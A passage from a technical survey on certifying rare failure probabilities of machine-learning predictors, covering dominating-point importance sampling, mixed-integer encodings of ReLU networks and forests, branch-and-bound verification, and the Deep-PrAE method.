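Bai and colleagues prove this for Gaussian inputs and a piecewise linear predictor g whose failure probability is positive at every threshold γ. They show that −ln μ grows like I(a*) and that E_q[Z²]/μ² grows at most polynomially in γ. The theorem extends to Gaussian-mixture inputs if the tester finds a separate list of points for each component.

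Their title includes random forests, but the theorem as stated does not cover them. A forest averages a finite number of leaf values, so its output has a maximum, and μ is exactly zero for any threshold above that maximum. In the forest experiments, they made failures rarer by shrinking the input noise while keeping the failure set fixed. A proposition in Bai and colleagues' 2021 paper covers that case, provided the dominating set is finite.

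Arief and colleagues allow any input distribution whose cumulant generating function satisfies standard smoothness and growth conditions. They assume that F is orthogonally monotone, that the tilt towards a* grows at most polynomially in γ, and that the tilted density is not too small in a small box just above a*. Monotonicity ensures that every point in the box is a failure, which gives a lower bound on μ.

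These assumptions about the shape of F are needed only for efficiency. If failures occur only at 4 ≤ x ≤ 4.001, the bound B = e⁻⁸ is still valid for draws from N(4,1), but B/μ rises from about 11 to 2,500. The estimate is poor because few draws land in such a thin slice, but the upper confidence bound computed from B remains correct.

### Repairing the two-tail example

In the two-tail problem, N(4,1) alone gave an estimate six times too low. Suppose the tester now draws half of the sample from N(4,1) and half from N(−3.6,1). The rates are I(4) = 8 and I(−3.6) = 6.48, so

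B = 2e^(−6.48) = 3.07×10⁻³.

With 10,000 draws, the estimate of the true value, 1.91×10⁻⁴, has a relative error of 2.5%. In a typical sample, thinning keeps about 622 failures, and the resulting binomial 95% upper confidence bound is 2.03×10⁻⁴. Making the shares proportional to e^(−I) puts 82% of the draws around −3.6 and reduces B to 1.87×10⁻³, which lowers the upper bound to 2.00×10⁻⁴.

The earlier sample from N(4,1) gave an upper bound of about 3.3×10⁻⁵ when the tester used the largest observed weight as B. The new bound comes from the same formula but is correct, because the tester now knows that failures also occur on the left and that there are none between −3.6 and 4.

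### A bound that needs no sampling

The same list of points also limits μ directly. Under a standard normal distribution, the probability of H_a depends only on the distance of a from the origin and equals Φ̄(‖a‖). Since the half-spaces cover F,

μ ≤ U = Φ̄(‖a₁‖) + … + Φ̄(‖a_r‖).

This bound holds with certainty, so it needs no confidence level. In the two-tail problem, the half-spaces do not overlap and their union is exactly the failure set, so U equals μ and sampling can only make the answer less precise.

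U usually exceeds μ because the half-spaces overlap and contain harmless inputs. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, the half-spaces overlap but contain no harmless inputs. A random walk takes ten Gaussian steps with a slight negative correlation, and failure means that its position reaches a threshold at any step. Each step contributes one half-space. With a step size of σ = 0.2, their estimates of the failure probability are around 9.2×10⁻⁸. The reported probabilities fit a threshold of 3, for which U is 1.12×10⁻⁷, about 20% higher than the estimates.

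To find out how much of U consists of real failures, the tester can draw from the half-spaces themselves. First choose half-space j with probability Φ̄(‖a_j‖)/U, then draw from p restricted to it. Only the coordinate along a_j has to come from a normal tail, so such draws are easy to generate. An input that lies in N(x) of the half-spaces has

q(x) = p(x) N(x)/U, and hence w(x) = U/N(x) ≤ U.

The bound on the weights is now U, the upper bound on the failure probability that holds without sampling. If n draws produce no failure, the upper bound on that probability falls from U to about 3U/n at 95% confidence. Bai and colleagues cite earlier mixtures for failure sets that are unions of known half-spaces, including a 2018 method by Ahn and Kim.

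| Proposal in the two-tail problem | B | Typical 95% bound, 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| N(4,1) alone | None | None from a weight bound |
| Equal shares at 4 and −3.6 | 3.07×10⁻³ | 2.03×10⁻⁴ |
| Shares proportional to e^(−I) | 1.87×10⁻³ | 2.00×10⁻⁴ |
| p restricted to the two half-lines | 1.91×10⁻⁴ | 1.91×10⁻⁴ |

For a single half-space, B is about 2.5‖a‖ times as large for the shifted Gaussian as for the restricted distribution. Even so, the shifted Gaussian needs few draws to improve on U, the upper bound available without sampling. If the tester knows only that failures lie at x ≥ 4, U is 3.17×10⁻⁵, and 32 draws from N(4,1) without a failure are enough to give a smaller upper bound.

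### Many points and many dimensions

With equal shares, B is proportional to the number of dominating points r. Bai and colleagues tested two classifiers of telescope images with 10 input features by adding Gaussian noise to one correctly classified input. The random forest had 53 dominating points and the neural network had 217. If no draw fails, the upper bound is proportional to B, so the network's 217 points make it 217 times as large as a single point would. Shares proportional to e^(−I) make B smaller when most of the points are much less likely than a*. In the random walk example with σ = 0.2, B is only 1.4 times e^(−I(a*)) with these shares, compared with 10 times e^(−I(a*)) with equal shares.

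If many points are about equally likely, unequal shares don't help. The worst case is a round boundary. When failure means ‖x‖ ≥ 4 in two dimensions, every point on the circle is a dominating point, since the half-plane at each point touches the circle only there. But the tester can instead use twelve points slightly inside the circle, the midpoints of the sides of an inscribed regular polygon. These points are 4 cos 15° = 3.86 from the centre, and the half-planes beyond the sides cover F. They give U = 6.7×10⁻⁴, twice the true probability of 3.35×10⁻⁴.

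This remedy needs many more half-spaces in higher dimensions. If each half-space is at least 71% of the sphere's radius from the sphere's centre, it covers a cap with an angular radius of at most 45°. Covering the whole sphere then takes at least 256 half-spaces in 15 dimensions and more than 10¹¹⁷ in 784.

A network of rectified linear units (neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) has flat boundaries, so its dominating set can be finite. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* bounds the number of points by 2 raised to the number of neurons. Each pattern of active and inactive neurons defines a convex region where the network is linear, so F has at most one convex piece per pattern. The proof assumes that every dominating point is a local minimum of the rate function, but Bai and colleagues (2021) say this need not be true. The bound still holds if the tester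 always adds the most likely failure not yet covered. By the argument for convex sets, the half-space of each added point covers whatever part of its piece was still uncovered, so each piece contributes at most one point.

For 40 neurons this limit is about 10¹², far more than the number of points found in practice. The appendix also shows that no fixed number of points is enough for every outer approximation learned from samples. In its two-dimensional example, the true failure boundary is straight, but the learned boundary can closely follow a circular arc and so require arbitrarily many points.

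The dimension does not appear in the weight bound. A convex failure set whose nearest point is 5.6 standard deviations away has B = e^(−15.7) in both 2 and 784 dimensions. But the failures may fill a much smaller part of the half-space when there are more dimensions.

Suppose the system fails only if all ten of its independent standard normal inputs exceed 1.5. This failure set is convex and has one dominating point, at a distance of 4.74. The half-space at that point has probability 1.05×10⁻⁶, but the true failure probability μ is 1.8×10⁻¹², about 600,000 times smaller. If the tester draws 10,000 samples from p restricted to the half-space, they almost certainly contain no failures and give an upper bound of 3.1×10⁻¹⁰. The shifted Gaussian produces about ten failures, but their weights are so small compared with B that thinning almost always discards all of them, and the bound is 3.9×10⁻⁹.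 Both bounds are valid and much tighter than the half-space probability, but they are still far above μ.

The efficiency theorems do not show this effect because they keep the dimension fixed while γ grows. In this example, the squared relative error of one draw from the shifted Gaussian is about 38,000, and with 20 inputs it would be roughly the square of that.

### Leaving out minor points

Finding every dominating point can be impractical. Bai and colleagues (2021) estimated how often Gaussian noise changes a network's classification of a 784-pixel handwritten digit. The network had only 40 hidden neurons, but finding the first 100 dominating points took a week, and many more may have remained.

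They argue that the tester often does not need the rest. Missing a minor point can make the true variance enormous, as in the two-tail family with k above 1, but at realistic sample sizes the estimate is too low only by the small probability of the missed region. They therefore propose judging a method by how close its estimate is likely to be to μ, instead of by its variance. A method is strongly probabilistically efficient if, for some sample size that grows subexponentially in log(1/μ), the relative error of its estimate tends to zero with any chosen probability below 1.

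Their main argument splits F into a part F₁ that the proposal handles efficiently and a remainder F₂. If r₁ is the relative error of one draw when estimating p(F₁), then with probability at least 1−ε the estimate differs from μ by a relative error of at most

√(r₁² / (n(ε − n q(F₂)))) + p(F₂)/μ.

The first term is ordinary sampling error, adjusted for the chance that a draw lands in F₂. The second is the missing share, the level at which accuracy stops improving in Choi and Glynn's analysis. Under standard large deviations assumptions and with a finite dominating set, Bai and colleagues prove that both terms vanish if the mixture includes every dominating point tied for most likely, even if it omits the others.

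In a random walk experiment with σ = 0.2 and 10,000 draws, a proposal using only the likeliest point gave an estimate of 9.15×10⁻⁸, with a 95% margin of 0.52×10⁻⁸. Using all ten points gave 9.23×10⁻⁸, with a margin of 1.12×10⁻⁸. The margin more than doubled because the draws were split equally among the points, which sent most of them to less important regions. Shares proportional to e^(−I) would send 72% of the draws to the likeliest point and should avoid much of this increase. For the digit classifier, mixtures of 1 to 41 points gave nearly identical estimates, which also matched naive sampling wherever failures were common enough for it to work.

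This is good evidence that a partial list can give an accurate estimate, but it does not make that estimate an upper bound. Bai and colleagues describe their criterion as a complement to the variance-based ones and call it "safer" to use all the points when feasible. They also define a weak version that requires only that the relative error stay below 1, so a method that always misses five-sixths of the failure probability could satisfy it.

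They also construct a confidence interval from the empirical Bernstein formula, using a weight bound computed only from the points in the mixture. Its coverage is guaranteed only in the limit as failures become infinitely rare, and it can be poor even when failures are already very rare. Suppose the system fails at x ≥ 4 or x ≤ −4.2, and the tester includes only the likelier point, 4, in the mixture. The left tail holds 30% of the failure probability. With 10,000 draws, the upper end of the 95% interval is typically 3.4×10⁻⁵, below the true value of 4.5×10⁻⁵, so the interval misses the true value in practically every run. If both thresholds move outward in the same proportion, the left tail's share of the failure probability μ does not fall below 5% until μ is about 10⁻¹⁴.

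For a certificate, the tester must first prove that the omitted points are negligible, which is easy when the points are known. The tester leaves them out of the mixture, counts only failures in the half-spaces of the remaining points, and adds the half-space probabilities of the omitted points to the upper bound. In this example, the thinned binomial bound for x ≥ 4 is 3.33×10⁻⁵ and the half-line x ≤ −4.2 adds 1.33×10⁻⁵, for a total of 4.7×10⁻⁵. The total is valid at the same confidence level because the added term is exact.

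The difficult case is a search that stops before finding every dominating point. If the search finds failures in order of distance, every failure it has not covered is at least as far from the centre as the last point found. The probability of the uncovered failures is therefore at most the probability that an input lies beyond that distance in any direction. The distance needed to bring this bound below 10⁻⁸ is 5.7 standard deviations in one dimension, 7.6 in ten, and 32 in the 784 dimensions of the digit problem, where a typical input lies at about 28.

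## Finding every dominating point in a network or tree ensemble

The weight bound B is valid only if the half-spaces of the listed points cover every failure. When the tester knows the predictor's trained parameters, an optimisation solver can find the points and prove that the list is complete. *Designing Importance Samplers to Simulate Machine Learning Predictors via Optimization* (Huang, Lam and Zhao, 2018) described this search for small networks and random forests. Bai and colleagues extended it to more kinds of network layer and added the efficiency theorem.

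### The cutting-plane search

The search is easiest to state in coordinates where the input distribution is standard normal:

1. Find the failure closest to the origin, a₁, by minimising ‖x‖² subject to g(x) ≥ γ.
2. Add the constraint a₁·(x−a₁) < 0, which removes the half-space beyond a₁, and minimise again. The solution is a₂.
3. Keep adding one constraint for each new point until the solver proves that no input satisfies all of them.

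In the two-tail problem, with failures at x ≥ 4 or x ≤ −3.6, the first solve returns −3.6 and the second returns 4. The third proves that no failure lies between them, so the search ends. Finding all r points takes r + 1 solves, the last of which proves that none are missing.

The list contains no redundant points. The constraints keep each new point out of the half-spaces of earlier points. Each new point is also at least as far from the origin as the earlier ones, and every other input in its half-space is farther still, so its half-space contains none of the earlier points. Removing any point would therefore leave at least that point uncovered.

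Solvers accept only constraints with ≤ or ≥, so the strict inequality can't be used directly. With ≤ 0 in place of < 0, a₁ still satisfies the constraint, and the second solve would return a₁ again. The tester can instead require a₁·(x−a₁) ≤ −ε for some small ε. The search may then miss failures in a thin strip just in front of the hyperplane, where the overshoot is between −ε and 0. By the weight formula for shifted Gaussians, the weight in that strip is at most e^ε times its value at a₁, so multiplying B by e^ε restores the guarantee. With ε = 0.001, this raises B by 0.1%.

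### Writing the predictor as linear constraints

The quantity to minimise is quadratic, so only the constraint g(x) ≥ γ still has to be written in a form that a solver can handle. Networks of rectified linear units and tree ensembles are both made of simple pieces, and binary variables can indicate which piece an input falls in. This gives a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

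A rectified linear unit turns its input t into y = max(t, 0). Suppose that t always lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The encoding, which Huang and colleagues take from Tjeng and Tedrake, uses one binary variable z and four constraints:

y ≥ t, y ≥ 0, y ≤ uz, y ≤ t − l(1−z).

If z = 1, the first and last constraints force y = t, so y ≥ 0 requires t ≥ 0. If z = 0, the middle two force y = 0, so y ≥ t requires t ≤ 0. A unit whose input never changes sign needs no binary variable.

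If the limits l and u are too narrow, the program excludes real inputs and may miss failures. Limits that are too wide are safe but slow the solver down. A solver typically starts by letting z take any value between 0 and 1, which allows y to be as large as u(t−l)/(u−l). At t = 0, where the true output is 0, limits of ±1 allow y to reach 0.5, while limits of ±10 allow it to reach 5. The looser this first approximation is, the more combinations of binary values the solver has to examine.

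For a tree, consider a split that asks whether xᵢ ≤ c. Here z = 1 means yes. If c and every input coordinate lie between −M and M, the constraints are

xᵢ ≤ c + 2M(1−z), xᵢ > c − 2Mz.

Each leaf also has a non-negative variable, and these variables sum to 1 within each tree. At every split, the variables of the leaves on the "yes" side sum to at most z, and those on the "no" side sum to at most 1−z. These constraints force the variable of the leaf that x reaches to be 1 and all the others to be 0. The ensemble's output is then a weighted sum of leaf values, and it must be at least γ.

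The number of variables and constraints grows linearly with the number of neurons or tree nodes. The number of binary variables, which matters more for the solving time, can be much smaller. A forest needs only one binary variable for each distinct split point, even if many trees share that point. For example, one of Huang and colleagues' forests has three trees with 563, 535 and 565 nodes, so it has about 830 splits. They trained it on a grid with 21 values per input. If the training program put each split halfway between two training values, as is usual, the forest has at most 78 distinct split points across its two inputs.

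Bai and colleagues also give encodings for other layers. Convolution, normalisation and average pooling are linear and need no binary variables, while max pooling needs one for each input it compares. Classifiers often end in a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities. The encoding can omit this layer because softmax doesn't change which category scores highest. To require a misclassification, the program uses one binary variable per wrong category and constrains at least one of those categories to score at least as high as the right one.

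### Two-dimensional tests

The first experiments use two inputs with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Bai and colleagues used a formula to label 2,601 grid points in the square [0,5]², then trained both a network with two hidden layers and a forest of three trees on them. They set g to −∞ outside the square, so only inputs inside it can fail. For comparison, they ran importance sampling with draws uniform over the square. Each estimate used 50,000 draws.

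In the first problem, the failures form one roughly convex region, and the search returned one dominating point, at (3.37, 2.61) for the network and (3.05, 2.65) for the forest. As the noise shrank and failures became rarer, the relative error of one importance-sampling draw rose from about 2.5 to 10 for the network and from 2.5 to 5 for the forest. With uniform draws, it rose from 5 to 55 for the network and from 5 to 40 for the forest. Where failures were rarest, uniform sampling would therefore need about 30 times as many draws as importance sampling for the network and 64 times as many for the forest.

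The second problem has two separate failure regions, and the search found a dominating point for each. These are (0.113, 4.162) and (4.187, 3.587) for the network, and (0, 4.15) and (3.75, 3.55) for the forest. This confirms that the search continues past the first region, but it is a weak test of the estimate, because leaving out the second point would hardly have changed the result. With σ = 1, the half-space beyond the network's second point has probability 1.8×10⁻⁸, about 1/900 of the probability beyond the first.

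Ignoring inputs outside the square has a larger effect. It noticeably lowers the second forest's failure probability, although Bai and colleagues state that it barely matters. The forest's first dominating point, (0, 4.15), lies on the edge of the square. The training values of x₁ were 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so no split on x₁ lies below 0.05. The forest therefore gives every input with negative x₁ the same output as the input with x₁ = 0 and the same x₂, so it also fails at every point directly to the left of (0, 4.15), such as (−1, 4.15). If the failure region inside the square roughly follows the labelling formula, including inputs with negative x₁ would make μ four or five times as large at σ = 1.

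The agreement between the two estimators could not reveal the omitted failures, because both count failures only inside the square. The half-space beyond (0, 4.15) contains those failures, so the search and the weight bound remain correct. To count them, the tester only has to run the forest on every draw instead of treating inputs outside the square as safe.

### The telescope classifiers

The larger experiment uses the two telescope-image classifiers from the previous section, which distinguish particle showers caused by gamma rays from those caused by cosmic rays. Their data set, MAGIC, contains 19,020 images, each summarised by 10 numbers. A forest of ten trees classified 85.6% of the test images correctly, and a network with two hidden layers classified 87% correctly. The failure probability is the chance that Gaussian noise changes the classifier's answer for one correctly classified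 image.

The search found 53 dominating points for the forest and 217 for the network. The noise had equal variance in every direction, so changing that variance rescales all distances equally and does not move the dominating points, which means one search is enough for every noise level. Bai and colleagues tested variances from 0.03 to 0.1 and used 50,000 draws for each estimate, or about 940 per dominating point for the forest and 230 for the network.

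They call the estimates very accurate because the 95% confidence intervals are narrow. But in the two-tail problem, the interval was also narrow when the estimate was six times too low. The completed search is better evidence, because the solver proved that no failure lies outside all the half-spaces.

### What the final proof depends on

Mistakes in the earlier solves do not invalidate the result, because the weight bound needs only a list of half-spaces that cover F. The points that define them don't have to be exact minimisers. If a solver stops early and returns a point slightly too far out, its half-space may leave some failures uncovered, but a later solve will find them and add another point. The tester could even guess the whole list, provided that the last solve correctly proves that the half-spaces cover F.

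For larger forests, Huang and colleagues find dominating points approximately. They maximise the forest's output within a ball around the origin and adjust the ball's squared radius by bisection until they know it to within 0.01. Fixing the ball makes the problem easier because the solver can then handle the trees one at a time, using Benders decomposition. For a convex failure set, a point found this way lies within 0.1 of the true dominating point. This error slightly tilts the resulting half-space, which can add a few points to the list.

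The last solve is reliable only if the program describes the network that will run. The encoding assumes exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds every result, and rounded sums depend on the order of the additions, which varies between machines. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves a property of a network or finds a counterexample. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents a search that finds inputs for which complete verifiers give wrong guarantees because of rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that existing sound verifiers bound the full-precision model instead of the deployed one. *TAO* (2025) adds that the software that schedules and merges operations can make a deployed network's output vary.

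A margin can deal with this. If the tester can show that rounding changes g by at most η, then every failure of the deployed network satisfies g(x) ≥ γ − η in exact arithmetic, so a search with the threshold γ − η covers all of them. The draws still use the deployed network and the original threshold. The search may return more points or closer ones, which makes B somewhat larger, but the upper confidence bound stays valid. The margin also allows for small violations of g(x) ≥ γ that the solver tolerates. It does not help if numerical error makes the solver discard a set of inputs that contains a failure. Ruling that out requires exact arithmetic or an independent check of the solver's proof.

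The proof also covers only a finite box, because the constants l, u and M require one. Bai and colleagues correctly argue that a large enough box contains every dominating point, since each has finite coordinates, but their argument doesn't show how large the box must be. The tester can count only failures inside the box and add the probability of all inputs outside it to the upper bound. For ten independent standard normal inputs, a box extending seven standard deviations in each direction excludes a probability of 2.6×10⁻¹¹. For 784 inputs, a box extending 7.5 standard deviations excludes 5×10⁻¹¹. Both are negligible for a target of 10⁻⁸, though a wider box loosens l and u, which slows the solver.

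### Guarantees for predictors with bounded output

The efficiency theorem of Bai and colleagues requires failures to remain possible at every threshold γ. A forest violates this condition because its output is bounded. The toy networks also violate it, because the experiments exclude all inputs outside a square, and a continuous function on a square has a maximum. For both kinds of predictor, some experiments make failures rarer by shrinking the noise at a fixed threshold, a limit the theorem doesn't cover.

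The guarantees for a single problem, meaning one forest, one threshold and one noise level, do not use any such limit. A complete list of dominating points still gives a valid weight bound, a valid upper confidence bound and the half-space sum that bounds μ without sampling. The search also always ends, because a forest's failures fill a finite number of boxes and each box contributes at most one point, as does each linear piece of a network.

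For the forest, we can no longer predict how many draws an accurate estimate needs as γ rises. The failure region may shrink to a thin box while its nearest point barely moves, which leaves the upper bound far above μ.

### How far the search scales

In Bai and colleagues' 2022 version, finding the first dominating point took between 0.2 and 0.44 seconds for networks with two inputs and 150 to 200 hidden neurons. Adding neurons made no clear difference. For the digit classifier, which had 784 inputs but only 40 hidden neurons, finding the first 100 points took a week, or about 1.7 hours each on average. The number of inputs and the number of points seem to affect the running time more than the number of neurons does.

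The problem is NP-hard in general, as Bai and colleagues note for mixed-integer quadratic programs, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

Worst-case hardness is a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify, and tools for complete verification have improved by exploiting structure. Most of these tools use branch and bound, which computes upper and lower limits on the network's output over a set of inputs. If the limits are too loose to give an answer, the tool splits the set and tries again. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) report in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that the leading tools in recent international competitions, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Marabou, use this approach. The strongest methods split on whether a hidden unit is active and process many branches in parallel on graphics processors.

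These tools can't minimise distance directly, but they can carry out the final check, which is the only step that has to be correct. The tester defines

h(x) = min{g(x) − γ, a₁·(a₁−x) − ε, …, a_r·(a_r−x) − ε}

and asks the tool to prove that h is negative throughout the box. If it is, no failure lies outside the half-spaces by more than the tolerance ε. A minimum of linear functions and a network output is itself a network of rectified linear units, so this is an ordinary verification query. If the proof fails, the counterexample is an uncovered failure, and the tester can add a half-space for it. A fast heuristic can therefore propose the points, and the slow exact method has to run only when the list looks complete.

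The search also works on a classifier trained to imitate a black-box system. Arief and colleagues use it this way, as the next section explains.

### Bounding the probability by splitting the input space

Branch and bound can also bound the failure probability directly, without dominating points or random draws. Boetius and colleagues start with one box that contains all inputs and repeat four steps:

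1. Select the undecided boxes with the largest probability under p.
2. Compute limits on the network's output over each box. They use CROWN, a method that passes linear bounds through the layers.
3. If the limits show that every input in a box fails, or that none does, mark the box as decided.
4. Split each remaining box in two along one input.

The total probability of the boxes that fail is a lower bound on μ. Adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound. Both bounds hold with certainty whenever the tester stops. Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to μ if the splitting rule eventually divides every input and the output equals the threshold with probability zero.

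For independent Gaussian inputs, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional normal probabilities. For correlated inputs, an extra linear layer at the start of the network converts independent inputs into correlated ones. When an input has no upper limit, the algorithm splits its range at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the remaining unbounded part has negligible probability. Boetius and colleagues don't account for rounding errors, though they note that the method could be extended to do so.

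Their tests include ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The table shows bounds on the probability that a uniformly random input violates a safety property. The exact values come from an earlier program by Marzari and colleagues, which ran on more powerful hardware.

| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | Bounds after 1 hour | Exact value | Time for exact value |
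|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N₄,₉ | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

In a second test, only two of the five inputs varied. Bounding the probability of one output category took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier method, SpaceScanner. A third test checked whether income predictors treat men and women alike, using networks with a single hidden layer of ten neurons. The method solved problems with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes each, but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. With four inputs, it took about as long on networks of up to 10,000 neurons as on small ones. Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks may not have had more complicated decision boundaries.

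Failures in the ACAS Xu test are common enough for naive sampling. For N₄,₉, a typical sample of 10,000 draws contains about 15 failures and gives a 99.9% upper confidence bound of 0.31%. An hour of branch and bound gives an upper bound of 0.29%, which is only slightly tighter but is certain, and it also gives a lower bound.

### Why rare failures need many boxes

Branch and bound does not rely on observing failures, so a small μ is not an obstacle in itself. The difficulty is that boxes straddling the boundary of F stay undecided, and their total probability must be small compared with μ.

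The number of boxes needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose that failures fill a half-space four standard deviations from the centre and that its boundary is not parallel to any side of the boxes. Boxes of width h that straddle the boundary have a total probability of at least about φ(4)h, or 4.2μh. To keep this below 10% of μ, h must be at most about 0.024. Within three standard deviations of the most likely failure, the boundary then passes through roughly 250^(d−1) boxes when there are d inputs, which is 250 boxes for two inputs and about 4 billion for five. Even an upper bound within a factor of two of μ needs about 400,000 boxes for five inputs. Importance sampling centred on the dominating point needs about 450 draws for a relative error of 10%, regardless of the number of inputs.

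Later methods use better-shaped regions. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on whether a hidden unit is active, as the best ordinary verifiers do. Once the signs of all units are fixed within a region, the network is linear there and the upper and lower bounds coincide. The method is sound and ends after finitely many steps. But these regions have slanted sides, so calculating their probabilities takes a lot of computation. Boetius and colleagues give this as their reason for splitting on inputs instead.

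Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, also use boxes but choose them more carefully. They sample inputs in the most probable undecided box, keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the failure threshold, and fit a regression tree to them. The tree's leaves become the new boxes, and CROWN checks each one. The random samples affect only how the box is divided, so the bounds remain certain. On benchmarks that include ACAS Xu and a controller for landing a rocket, the method was up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound.

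For Gaussian inputs, Li and colleagues start from a bounded region that contains, for example, more than 99.999% of the probability. The probability outside this region counts towards the upper bound on μ, so certifying an upper bound of 10⁻⁸ would require a starting region that leaves out less than 10⁻⁸ of the probability.

Calculating the exact failure probability is harder in theory than determining whether any failure exists. Boetius and colleagues cite a proof by Marzari and colleagues that the problem is #P-complete when inputs are uniformly distributed, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

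### When an exact sum is possible

A single decision tree needs neither a search nor further splitting, because its leaves already divide the input space into boxes on which the output is constant. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables and a leaf covers aᵢ < xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for each input i, then

μ = Σ ∏ᵢ [Φ(bᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the leaves whose value is at least γ and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The calculation takes one product per failing leaf, and it is no harder for μ = 10⁻¹² than for μ = 0.1.

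In an ensemble, the trees' splits together cut the space into many more boxes than a single tree's splits do. If each split point in the toy forests lies halfway between two training values, the split points are multiples of 0.05 between 0.05 and 4.95, so they create at most 100 × 100 = 10,000 rectangles. Summing over these exactly would have given μ without any sampling. With ten inputs and only ten split points on each, there are already 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, boxes, so an ensemble like the telescope forest needs a search or a sampler.

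### Sampling only the undecided boxes

The tester can also stop branch and bound early and finish with random draws. Let L be the total probability of the boxes that certainly fail, and G that of the undecided boxes. Drawing from p restricted to the undecided boxes is simple: choose a box in proportion to its probability, then draw each input from its distribution within the box. If s is an upper confidence bound on the share of these draws that fail, then

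μ ≤ L + Gs

with the same confidence.

For N₄,₉, one hour of splitting leaves L = 0.08% and G = 0.21%. Since the exact value is 0.15%, about a third of the undecided probability consists of failures. Ten thousand draws from the undecided boxes would typically give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.152%. This bound is close to the exact value, which took more than 12 hours to compute, but it holds with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

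The gain is larger when failures are rare. If splitting proves that all but 10⁻⁵ of the input distribution is safe and finds no box that certainly fails, 3,000 failure-free draws from the undecided boxes are enough to show that μ is below 10⁻⁸ at 95% confidence. Naive sampling would need 300 million failure-free draws to show the same.

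## Learning an outer approximation when the system is a black box

The cutting-plane search requires a formula for the failure set, but a driving simulator shows only whether a given input fails. Arief and colleagues designed Deep-PrAE (deep probabilistic accelerated evaluation) for this case. They presented it at the AISTATS conference in 2021 and later published a longer version in *Operations Research*.

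Stage 1 of the method uses labelled test runs to learn a set that contains every failure. Stage 2 finds that set's dominating points and estimates the set's probability by importance sampling. The guarantee that the set contains every failure depends on orthogonal monotonicity, the assumption that raising any coordinate of a failing input leaves it failing.

### What a passing test rules out

Under this assumption, a passing test at x rules out failure at every input that is no larger than x in any coordinate. These inputs form a box with x at its upper corner and no lower limit. The hull of the passing tests is the union of their boxes, and F lies entirely outside it.

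No smaller set is certain to contain F. If x lies outside the hull, no passing test is at or above x in every coordinate, so a system that also failed at x and at every point above it would have given the same test results.

Suppose a system has two independent standard normal inputs and fails when their sum is at least 8, so that μ = 7.7×10⁻⁹. The tester knows only that failures are monotone, so if the system passes at one point, it also passes at every point that is no larger in either coordinate. The system passes tests at (1.9, 6), (3.9, 3.9) and (6, 1.9). Any failure must then have one coordinate above 6, or one above 3.9 and the other above 1.9. The probability of this region is 2.8×10⁻⁶, which is therefore a proven upper bound on μ after three tests. Naive sampling would need about 1.1 million failure-free draws to establish the same bound at 95% confidence.

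### From the hull to a neural network

The tester could go straight to Stage 2 with the region outside the hull, an approach that *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* calls the lazy learner. This can require many dominating points, because the region's boundary is a staircase and different corners can need different points. In the example, three passing tests lead to four dominating points. In the 15-input driving test, the lazy learner had 5,644 dominating points.

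Deep-PrAE smooths the staircase by training a small network of rectified linear units on all the Stage 1 results. The network's output ĝ(x) is meant to be near 1 for failures and near 0 for passes, and it initially predicts failure when ĝ(x) is at least 1/2. Some of these predictions will be wrong, so the tester lowers the threshold from 1/2 to

κ̂ = min{ĝ(x) : x outside the hull}.

If this minimum is above 1/2, the tester can raise the threshold instead. Either way, every input outside the hull has an output of at least κ̂. The learned set S = {x : ĝ(x) ≥ κ̂} therefore contains all of F however badly the network was trained, though poor training makes S larger than necessary.

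The minimum must be taken over the whole region outside the hull, because a threshold that catches every failure in the sample can still miss others. Finding it requires solving another mixed-integer program. An input is outside the hull if it exceeds each passing test in at least one coordinate, and binary variables, one for each test and coordinate, can encode which coordinate that is. With 10,000 passing tests and 15 coordinates, this takes up to 150,000 binary variables, although the tester can drop any box that lies inside another.

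The rest works as in the previous two sections, with S in place of F. The size of the network limits the number of dominating points, no matter how many tests were run in Stage 1. For the driving test, the network reduced the number of points from 5,644 to 42. If no draw failed, the mixture used equal shares, and the most likely point were the same, a bound based on B would be 134 times as large with 5,644 points as with 42.

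### A guarantee on one side only

Stage 2 estimates p(S), the probability of the learned set, rather than μ. Checking whether a draw belongs to S takes one evaluation of the network and no simulation. Estimating p(S) also makes an efficiency proof possible, because the tester can check whether S meets the conditions of the earlier efficiency theorem but can't check this for F, which is unknown.

Since p(S) is at least μ, the estimate may be far too high. Arief and colleagues therefore ask only that it should not be far too low. Their relaxed efficiency certificate guarantees that the estimate falls below (1−ε)μ with probability at most δ, using a number of draws that grows only polynomially in log(1/μ). The proof is short. If the estimate is below (1−ε)μ, it is also below (1−ε)p(S), and Chebyshev's inequality gives

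P(p̂ < (1−ε)μ) ≤ r²/(nε²),

where p̂ is the estimate from n draws and r is the relative error of one draw when estimating p(S). If r² grows only polynomially in log(1/p(S)), it also grows only polynomially in log(1/μ), because log(1/p(S)) is the smaller of the two.

A fixed number of Stage 1 tests is enough for this theorem because S contains F whatever the tests are. But the theorem assumes that S satisfies the conditions of the earlier theorem. That assumption does not follow from the monotonicity of F, because a trained network need not be monotone.

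The certificate alone is easy to satisfy, since a procedure that always reports 1 satisfies it with a single draw. Deep-PrAE's usefulness depends on how close p(S) is to μ, which the certificate does not address.

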